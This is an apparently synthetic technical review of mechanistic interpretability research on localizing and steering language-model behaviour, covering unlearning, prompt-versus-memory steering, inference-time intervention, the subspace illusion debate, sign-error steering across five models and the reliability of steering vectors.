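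The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Lee and colleagues made the cleaner comparison because they changed only the location, but they measured forgetting without trying to recover the information. An edit in the wrong place may hide a fact just as well as an edit in the right place until someone retrains the model. For the same reason, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that tests of unlearning should examine a model's parameters as well as its answers.

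Developers can also decide where knowledge goes while they train the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers confined unwanted knowledge to selected weights during training so that they could remove it later. After removal, the model took 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover the knowledge, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had unlearned the material after training recovered it within 50 steps. This is better evidence that location helps with control than most edits to finished models provide, but the method requires developers to know in advance what to remove.

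Control also depends on how much a fact's representation overlaps with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. Unlearning did less damage to the retained knowledge in models that represented it more separately from the unwanted knowledge.

Facts may be easier to target than skills in some respects. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes that localization beats random choice in unlearning mainly when the target is factual knowledge, because circuits dominated by MLPs change less during further training than circuits dominated by attention. If so, the failure of causal tracing doesn't mean that facts are harder to localize than other targets.

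### Choosing between the prompt and memory

A developer can get a model to use a new fact without changing the stored one, by putting the new fact in the prompt and making the model rely on the prompt over its memory. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a single direction that controls which of the two the model uses.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it, and a question about the capital. The right answer was "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. To make sure the model could do this reliably, they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples. Their measure, pair accuracy, counts an example as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions.

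To test where the model chooses which source to use, the experiment used pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. Attention outputs at the last token were copied from one run into the other. Copying those from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The answers entered the residual stream later, and layer 24 contributed to both. The model therefore seems to choose its source before it retrieves the answer.

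Minder and colleagues then searched for a direction $u$ at layer 16. In each pair of runs, they exchanged only the part of the activation that lies along $u$, and used gradient descent to find the $u$ that best switched the answer. To control the model, they set the projection on $u$ to a fixed value $c$:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u.$$

They used $c$ = 6 for the prompt and $c$ = −6 for memory. If $h$ = (2, 1) and $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of $h$ onto $u$ is 2. Setting it to 6 changes $h$ to (4.4, 4.2), and setting it to −6 changes $h$ to (−2.8, −5.4). Unlike ordinary steering, this method gives every activation the same final projection.

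With the written instruction removed and only the projection set, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it had the instruction and no steering. The direction also worked in models that had not been fine-tuned for the task:

- In the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, pair accuracy was 73% without any examples, well above what the written instruction achieved.
- In the base model, steering did even better than in the fine-tuned model when the prompt contained ten examples, but scored 0% without examples, because this model had not learned to follow instructions.
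- In a fine-tuned version of the base model, steering was relatively ineffective, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which the researchers found the direction.

The same procedure found a direction in Gemma 2 9B and another in Mistral 7B, and each also worked in other versions of its model. The Llama direction also worked on questions that need an extra reasoning step and on arithmetic with redefined numbers, where it matched or beat the written instruction. It worked better when the model could copy the answer from the prompt than when it had to work the answer out.

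None of this changes a stored fact. With "The Space Needle is in Paris" in the prompt, a researcher could get "Paris" at one setting and "Seattle" at the other. Layer 16 only has to carry the choice between the two cities, not store either one, so an intervention on activations can work there even if the weights that created the signal are elsewhere. For the same reason, the method can't delete a fact, and someone who can change the setting can bring the old answer back.

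### How general is this direction?

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction for the same choice without first fine-tuning a model. They computed it as the difference between the mean activations for questions alone and for the same questions after a conflicting passage. They intervened at the layer where these two means had the lowest cosine similarity, so they chose the layer before testing how well steering worked there and tuned only the strength.

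The table shows how often four models answered only from memory or only from the prompt on NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions with altered passages. Each cell lists the figures for no steering, the method of Minder and colleagues, and the newer method, in that order.

| Model | Steering towards memory | Steering towards the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% / 53.5% / 56.8% | 49.4% / 52.3% / 55.5% |
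| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% / 50.8% / 54.6% | 36.7% / 46.1% / 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% / 58.6% / 80.9% | 52.6% / 60.7% / 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% / 52.1% / 59.0% | 45.8% / 54.6% / 60.2% |

Both methods shifted every model in the intended direction, but neither controlled the choice reliably. Llama answered from the prompt in only 55.5% of cases even when the stronger method steered it to do so. This figure is not directly comparable with the 83% above because the prompts and measures differ.

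The direction from NQ-Swap transferred unevenly. In Llama, it raised the share of answers that came from memory from 15.8% to 83.9% on one dataset of conflicts, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. It also improved the use of retrieved documents, raising Llama's score from 62% to 82% on a benchmark with deliberately false documents.

Steering reduced accuracy on questions that had no conflicting passage and that the unsteered model always answered correctly. Accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0% with steering towards memory, and to between 85.5% and 91.7% with steering towards the prompt. A developer would therefore want to steer only when a conflict arises, much as conditional steering adds a refusal vector only to certain requests.

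Part of the direction probably reflects the presence of extra text. A direction that Lou and colleagues built from irrelevant passages also steered the model towards memory, though less strongly. On one dataset, it raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 46.2% to 62.1%, while the direction built from conflicting passages raised it to 73.5%.

Single attention heads seem to be less dependable targets for controlling whether a model follows its prompt or its memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that heads that favour one can switch to favouring the other when the conflict between them changes slightly.

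The effect of a steering direction can also depend on how the prompt is framed. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) presented conflicting information either as an agent's memory or as ordinary context, and measured how far steering changed the model's preference for following that information. A direction built from the memory prompts lowered this preference by 2.30 on a log-probability scale, as intended. A direction built the same way from the ordinary-context prompts had almost no effect on those prompts (0.32), and the memory direction shifted the preference on them the wrong way, by 1.02.

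## Does a successful intervention prove that the behaviour was located?

In many of the experiments so far, a researcher changes the activations or weights at a chosen site in a model and sees the expected change in behaviour. Hase and colleagues gave one reason to doubt the inference that the behaviour is located at that site, since ROME could change a fact at nearly every layer. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the inference for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, where the evidence for a location at first looked strong.

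### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed a way to make models repeat fewer common falsehoods:

1. Give the model questions from TruthfulQA, each followed by a true or a false answer, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. LLaMA 7B has 1,024 heads. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many were no better than guessing.
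3. Choose the heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each chosen head $h$, compute the difference-in-means between true and false answers and scale it to length 1. Add this vector, $\theta_h$, to the head's output $o_h$ at every new token:

$$o_h' = o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h.$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along $\theta_h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

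The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by always answering "I have no comment". Using 48 heads, Li and colleagues raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions. In LLaMA 7B itself, the score was 30.5% without intervention, 31.2% with random directions, 35.4% when they intervened on all heads and 42.3% when they intervened on only the chosen ones. They made no claim about the mechanism, but these results make it look as if the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

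### Giving random heads a fair chance

Wang and Veitch repeated the method in Alpaca 7B with the 16 heads that had the best probes, then with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

But this comparison favours the chosen heads, because the same activations determine both which heads to use and which vectors to add. If a head's output is nearly the same for true and false answers, the difference between the averages is mostly noise. The intervention may fail because the vector is bad, even if the head would be a good place to intervene. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads.

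They found these edits by training. The objective raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones, up to a set margin. For a set of heads $S$ in one layer, the edit adds

$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. The matrix $W_h$ carries the output of head $h$ into the stream, and training chooses the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. Each $b_h$ replaces the difference-in-means vector. The number $a \cdot o$, where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, sets the strength separately for each token.

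Training such an edit on every head brought Alpaca's answers almost to the maximum scores for truthfulness and informativeness, far better than inference-time intervention had done. Trained edits at only the 16 chosen heads did about as well, and trained edits at the same random sets of heads that had failed before often did too.

Perhaps 16 heads give an edit enough flexibility to work whichever heads are chosen. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits worked as well as editing all heads. None of the five heads had high probe accuracy. If this sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, though an estimate from 24 heads is very rough. The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of head still made some difference.

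These edits are also less local than they sound. Wang and Veitch restricted which heads an edit could change, but $a \cdot o$ can draw on all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at one head could respond to information about truthfulness in another.

The heads with the best probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. These heads may affect those probabilities more than they affect what the model writes.

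### Why a trained edit works at so many sites

A difference-in-means vector can only strengthen a distinction that a head already makes. Suppose a head's average output is (2, 1) for both true and false answers. The difference is (0, 0), so there is nothing to add. A trained edit could still add (−1, 3) if that made later layers produce truthful answers. All heads write to the same residual stream, so many of them can deliver a useful signal whether or not they normally carry one. ROME is similarly unconstrained, because it uses gradient descent to find a value that produces the new fact.

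*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that this freedom matters. It compared a constant steering strength with one that varied with the context. Steering along a random direction or a single neuron in each layer rarely worked at constant strength but could work well when the strength varied, even though these directions did not reliably detect the concepts in question. The edits by Wang and Veitch also varied in strength from token to token.

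To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers often match parts of its activations to the algorithm's variables and then swap their values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex. A successful match is therefore informative only if the researcher limits the kinds of mapping allowed.

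### Do chosen heads ever beat random ones?

Wang and Veitch studied one concept in one model. One counterexample is enough to establish their main point, that a successful edit doesn't by itself prove that the behaviour was located. But their study doesn't show how often chosen sites are no better than random ones.

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) had already made a similar comparison in three models. They trained a fixed vector for each of about 3% of the heads and added it to that head. They compared choosing the heads at random, choosing them by probe accuracy, and training a scaling factor for every head, then keeping the heads with the largest factors. Besides multiple-choice TruthfulQA, they used MQuAKE, where the model reasons from a changed fact stated in the prompt, and CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships.

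| Task and model | No training | Random heads | Best probes | Largest scaling factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| MQuAKE, Gemma 7B | 23.3% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| MQuAKE, Llama 2 7B | 18.9% | 71.9% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| MQuAKE, Llama 2 13B | 25.4% | 67.1% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
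| CLUTRR, Gemma 7B | 60.2% | 86.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| CLUTRR, Llama 2 7B | 64.7% | 88.0% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| CLUTRR, Llama 2 13B | 64.7% | 90.7% | 87.6% | 89.7% |

Random heads achieved more than 80% of the gain from the heads with the largest scaling factors in eight of the nine cases, and 61% in the ninth. Still, in every model, the heads with the best probes beat random heads on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE but did worse than random heads on CLUTRR. When Yin and colleagues used the heads selected for one task to train on another, accuracy on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE fell by up to 10 points.

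Location therefore mattered somewhat more here than in Wang and Veitch's experiments. One likely reason is that the TruthfulQA test was multiple choice, the format in which Wang and Veitch also found a small advantage for the chosen heads. Another is that a fixed vector is less flexible than an edit whose strength varies.

How well location predicts control also depends on the model. Park and Jo compared causal tracing with factual edits in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the effects of tracing and editing varied almost identically across layers (correlation 0.98). In Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified, and the correlation was only 0.33.

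### The subspace illusion

Even an intervention along a single direction can give a misleading picture of how a model works. Minder and colleagues switched a model between its prompt and its memory by patching activations along one direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, such a patch is

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

To patch along a direction $v$, a researcher runs the model on prompt B and replaces the activation's projection on $v$ with its value from prompt A. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

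They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The input affects the output only through $h_3$. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

Patching along $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch turns the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs into activity in $h_2$. The unit that carries the input, $h_3$, hasn't changed, so the network doesn't store its input along $v$, even though the patch makes it look as if it does.

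An MLP's neuron activations have many dimensions that could contribute to this illusion. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in indirect object identification, where the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 supply this information, that later heads use it, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

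Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find two directions that would make the model choose the wrong name, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
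|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along that direction, minus the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that cannot affect the MLP's output, and in the residual stream it is the part that doesn't affect the main heads that use the name information. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

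They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, which suggests why ROME can work where a fact isn't stored. In layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it's fine for it to use a new path, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact.

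### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" and regard these directions as real features of how networks represent information. Several of them belonged to the group that developed the search method Makelov and colleagues used.

They argue that removing the disconnected part is a poor test because it can reject the right answer. In the tiny network, the right direction is clearly (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should be 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the shortened vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions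 in this network. A network with only one output is too simple to settle whether the test works in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues' stronger point is that the MLP effect is small. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They interpret this to mean that the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

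The reply also criticises the experiment on facts for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction found this way may not work for any other fact. This is a fair objection to treating the direction as a representation of factual knowledge, but the experiment also shows how easily a search can find a direction that changes an answer.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task and also found the position information in the residual stream after layer 8, with almost none in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel out, which would make their direction genuine. They consider this unlikely because similar directions should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

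Later work treats the problem as general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. This can be harmless, but the paper gives artificial examples in which the intervention works through a hidden path. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

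### Controls for location and for control

The evidence needed to show that a behaviour is located at a site depends on what "located" means. Any successful edit shows that the behaviour can be changed at that site. But a developer who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching a few attention heads needs to know that the model's truthfulness can't change without involving those heads. Wang and Veitch see no useful sense in which a behaviour is located at a site if editing there works no better than editing a random site.

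To support a claim that a behaviour is located at a site, a researcher should therefore compare that site with others, using equally flexible and well-tuned interventions. It also helps to choose the site before measuring the effect of intervening there, which Arditi and colleagues did not do when they selected the refusal direction. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chose groups of directions by how independent they were of one another before patching them. It worked in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it.

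The site must also contribute to the behaviour when nobody intervenes. Its activations should vary with the behaviour in ordinary runs, and ablating it should weaken the behaviour. If patching one direction works but patching the whole component does not, the researcher needs to explain why. Even then, the exact direction may remain uncertain, because adding a part that later layers ignore to a steering vector does not change its effect (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*).

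Checking one localization method against another is not enough, because both could be wrong in the same way. Testing methods on planted facts, as Boglioni and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but a method that finds planted information may do worse on information a model learned in ordinary training.

To claim control, a researcher has to show that the intervention is reliable, but doesn't have to show that the model normally uses the site. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested whether localization made it easier to correct AI agents' mistakes by changing their weights. It compared edits to selected parts of a model with edits to all layers, using the same training data and criteria fixed in advance. A localized edit counted as worthwhile if it trained at most a third as many weights as the edit to all layers and either corrected the agent at least as well or caused less damage.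 The results varied from model to model.

Researchers should preferably compare an intervention with several random ones. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo model along a random direction at the highest strength lowered its rate of social events in stories by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with this random direction, steering along a probe's direction raised the rate by 33.9 points one way and lowered it by 24.9 points the other way. The probe's direction clearly had a larger effect than the random one, but a different random direction could have given a different baseline.

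## Why does a located direction work for some models and behaviours and not others?

The same intervention can control a behaviour in one model and barely affect it in another. Agarwal and colleagues measured this variation by running one procedure on five models: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Phi-4 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They chose one kind of mathematical mistake and made numerical predictions for each model before examining the test data. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 were correct.

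### Flipping a wrong sign

The mistake is a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. In one case, Qwen had to find the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a number obtained by adding and subtracting products of the entries. It got every product right but wrote one minus where the rule requires a plus. This turned a term of −120 into +120, so Qwen answered 323 instead of 83.

The second task was integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied. Across both tasks, the researchers collected 3,253 solutions, some correct and some with sign errors. They used 1,000 to choose layers and settings and the other 2,253 for testing. In each test, the model reads its own solution up to the token before the sign, so the researchers can observe or change its choice of sign.

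To localize the decision, they applied the logit lens at every layer and computed the lead of the sign that the model went on to write:

$$\text{lead} = \text{logit(written sign)} - \text{logit(other sign)}.$$

They took the layer with the largest lead as the point where the model decided on the sign, and called the decision late if that layer was in the last quarter of the network. They excluded cases with a final lead below 2 logits. Most correct signs were also decided late, so late decisions are related to writing signs in general. The exception was Gemma on determinants, where only 36% of correct signs were decided late.

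The direction for the intervention comes from the model's weights. The final matrix has one row for each token, and the researchers subtracted the row for plus from the row for minus. They adjusted the result for the model's last rescaling step and scaled it to length 1. With $o$ as the output of an MLP and $d$ as this sign direction, the intervention is

$$o' = o - \alpha\,(d \cdot o)\,d.$$

At $\alpha$ = 1, this removes the direction. At $\alpha$ = 3, the highest strength in the main test, it reverses the MLP's contribution and doubles it, so a projection of 2 becomes −4. The intervention was applied at two late layers in each model. The table shows the results at $\alpha$ = 3 on the test data, for errors in which the model had written a minus.

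| Model | Determinants: errors decided late | Determinants: signs flipped | Integration: errors decided late | Integration: signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) |
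| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) |

Phi's decisions were the most consistently late, but its signs rarely flipped (6 of 173 and 4 of 108, including the first batch of solutions). Gemma had the highest flip rate on determinants, although its decisions on that task were the least consistently late. Random disturbance can't explain the flips, because a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs across all the models. However, the 93% for Llama is based on only 14 cases.

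These results concern a single token. At high strengths, solutions often ended without a readable final answer, so the researchers could not score complete solutions on a large scale.

### Why Phi barely moved

Wang and Veitch trained edits that could add whatever signal worked, but this intervention can only reverse what the two chosen layers already contribute. If the lead is $m$ and the layers contribute $c_1$ and $c_2$ logits to it, then, ignoring any reaction from later layers,

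$$\text{new lead} \approx m - \alpha\,(c_1 + c_2).$$

The sign flips when $\alpha(c_1 + c_2)$ is larger than $m$. The figures that Agarwal and colleagues report for determinant errors make it possible to compare Phi with Llama:

| | Phi-4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of the two layers | 2.8 logits | 2.8 logits |
| Expected drop in the lead at α = 3 | 8.5 logits | 8.4 logits |
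| Measured average drop | 8.0 logits | 7.2 logits |
| Median lead before the intervention | 17.8 logits | 7.1 logits |
| Signs flipped, plus and minus together | 6 of 145 | 71 of 163 |

The intervention moved both models by about the same amount, but Phi started with a much larger lead. A lead of 7.1 logits corresponds to odds of about 1,200 to 1 between the two signs, and Phi's lead of 17.8 logits corresponds to about 50 million to 1. By the formula, correcting a typical Phi error would take an $\alpha$ of more than 6.

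The researchers got both the lead and the contributions from the readouts they used for localization. They could therefore have predicted most of the difference between Phi and Llama before steering either model, but only if they had looked at the size of the lead as well as its depth.

The size of the lead is only part of the explanation. Setting the strength separately for each case in Phi flipped only about half the signs. In another test, intervening at a single Phi layer with $\alpha$ = 12 flipped 12 of 57.

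### Redundant layers and self-repair

A large lead can build up because many layers push towards the same sign. Suppose six layers each add 2 logits, for a lead of 12. Removing one layer's contribution leaves a lead of 10, so the model still writes the same sign. Reversing and doubling the contributions of two layers changes each from +2 to −4, which brings the lead down only to zero.

This redundancy makes single layers look unimportant. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the sign direction from one layer at a time, the lead on the test errors fell by at most 0.63 logits in every model except Llama. Removing it from five layers together had a much larger effect in some models. In Llama, this lowered the average lead on integration errors from 14.6 to 7.5 logits, while removing it from the single layer with the largest effect lowered the lead by 3.5. Removing the direction from random sets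 of five layers lowered the lead by 0.3 logits on average.

Models can also repair themselves as they run. When a researcher ablates one component, later components change their output and make up for part of what was lost. The backup heads for the name task in GPT-2 Small are an example. McGrath and colleagues described this self-repair in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda confirmed it at a larger scale in 2024.

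The sign experiments are better evidence for redundancy than for self-repair. In Qwen, ablating the best single layer lowered the lead on determinants by 0.46 logits, and ablating five layers together lowered it by 2.52. That is close to five times the single effect, which is roughly what one would expect if the layers' effects add up and nothing compensates. Demonstrating self-repair would require showing that the output of other layers changes after the ablation.

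Phi is a more extreme case, with contributions spread almost evenly over about 15 late layers. Replacing the outputs of all 15 with their averages lowered the lead on determinant errors by only 1.34 logits. This could be self-repair, but Phi wrote a minus in most of these solutions, so the averages themselves may favour a minus. If they do, the replacement would have left much of the push towards a minus in place.

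Phi's results also raise doubts about whether the decision was well located in that model. The localization measure records how deep in the network the lead peaks, not how many layers produce it. Removing the sign direction from the five layers chosen for Phi lowered the lead on determinants by 0.19 logits, whereas removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70 on average. The chosen layers therefore failed a basic causal test. Phi's results show that a late peak in the logit lens does not guarantee control, but they are less convincing as an example of a well-located mechanism that resists intervention.

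The researchers predicted that joint ablation would have no useful effect on Phi, presumably because they had already found none in the first batch of solutions. The test data confirmed this on new problems.

### Stamps and amplifiers

Layers can also contribute to the sign in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues call a layer a stamp if it pushes towards minus whichever sign the model writes, and an amplifier if it pushes towards the sign the model is about to write. The two differ only when the model writes a plus. When Qwen wrongly wrote a plus in a determinant, its layer 75 still pushed towards minus by 0.72 logits on average, as a stamp would. When Llama made the same error, its layer 79 pushed towards plus by 2.99 logits, as an amplifier would.

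The same subtraction therefore has different effects in the two models. In Qwen it reverses a stamp, so the lead of wrongly written plus signs over minus grew by 2.44 logits, and none of the 104 flipped. In Llama it reverses an amplifier, which weakens whichever sign the model favours, and 29 of 68 wrongly written plus signs on determinants flipped to minus.

A layer's role can vary from case to case. Gemma's layer 58 acted as a stamp on determinant errors and as an amplifier on correct determinants and in integration. Phi had one stamp layer and one amplifier layer. Qwen had a layer between its two stamps that pushed back towards plus, which could preserve a correct plus sign.

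All the stamps pushed towards minus. The researchers suggest this is because people writing mathematics put a sign on negative numbers but usually not on positive ones. They haven't measured this in training text, but Qwen's layer 78 was already a stamp in the base model, before instruction tuning. The whole collection also contains more wrong minus signs (1,037) than wrong plus signs (491).

They conclude that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers, which would let researchers predict whether it will work in a new model. Their own results don't support this. On both tasks, wrong minus signs flipped more often in Llama, their clearest example of an amplifier, than in Qwen, their clearest example of a stamp. The distinction is more useful for predicting what happens to plus signs than how often minus signs flip.

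### A control for minus signs

To correct mistakes with this intervention, a developer would need it to leave correct answers unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by applying the same direction at the same strength to correct solutions. The table gives the results for determinants, combining both batches where the researchers ran both.

| Model | Wrong minus flipped | Correct minus flipped | Wrong plus flipped | Correct plus flipped |
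|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 2 of 131 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 21 of 38 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 29 of 68 | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 104 | 0 of 29 |

In every model except Phi, the intervention flipped a larger share of correct minus signs than of wrong ones. In Llama, it flipped 95% of the correct ones. Llama solved 81% of the determinants without any intervention, so using this direction on every problem would make it much less accurate.

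The direction is the difference between two rows of the final matrix, so it controls whether the model writes a minus sign, regardless of whether a minus sign is correct. The layers themselves also seem to hold little that is specific to errors. Copying average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones corrected almost none of them.

The intervention's specificity depends on the task as well as the model. In integration by parts, it flipped none of Qwen's 50 correct minus signs but 79 of Mistral's 85 correct plus signs. The intervention is less specific in Mistral than in any other model in the study. But Mistral's wrong minus signs are among the easiest to flip, so it would rank near the top if only the flip rate on errors were measured.

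### Directional agreement and separability

The sign study varied the model and kept the target almost constant. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) instead steered one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, towards 36 behaviours. Each behaviour has its own set of two-choice questions. For example, a question testing a preference for immediate rewards offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

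In one study, researchers built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour at layer 13 from 250 questions, each paired once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. They then measured how much steering changed the gap between the logits of the two answers on 500 new questions. On average, steering moved the gap in the intended direction, but it moved the gap the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

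They then looked for properties of the training activations that could explain the variation. The first is directional agreement. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations for question $i$, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}.$$

This is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector. Suppose there are two questions for each of two behaviours:

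| | Differences | Steering vector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.99 |
| Behaviour B | (5, 0) and (−3, 4) | (1, 2) | 0.45 |

All four differences have length 5. For behaviour A, they point in nearly the same direction, so their average fits both questions. For behaviour B, they partly cancel when averaged, leaving a vector of length 2.2 that fits neither question well.

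The second property is separability, which measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector. After projecting every activation onto $s$, the researchers computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the two groups and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, then $d'$ is 4, and with bell-shaped distributions only about 2% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and about 31% lies on the wrong side.

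Among the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement or higher separability tended to have larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Agreement and separability were also correlated, so they probably reflect the same thing. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis (Braun, 2025), adds evidence that the direction of the differences matters more than their size. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied to a similar degree for every behaviour. But the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The steering vector is the average of the differences, so it is shorter when they point different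 ways and cancel, as with behaviour B.

Both measures use the activations already recorded to build the vector, so checking them before steering takes little extra work. But a researcher has to use the same kind of prompt when comparing behaviours. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions raised directional agreement, and with some of them ten pairs of prompts were enough to produce a stable vector, but no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others.

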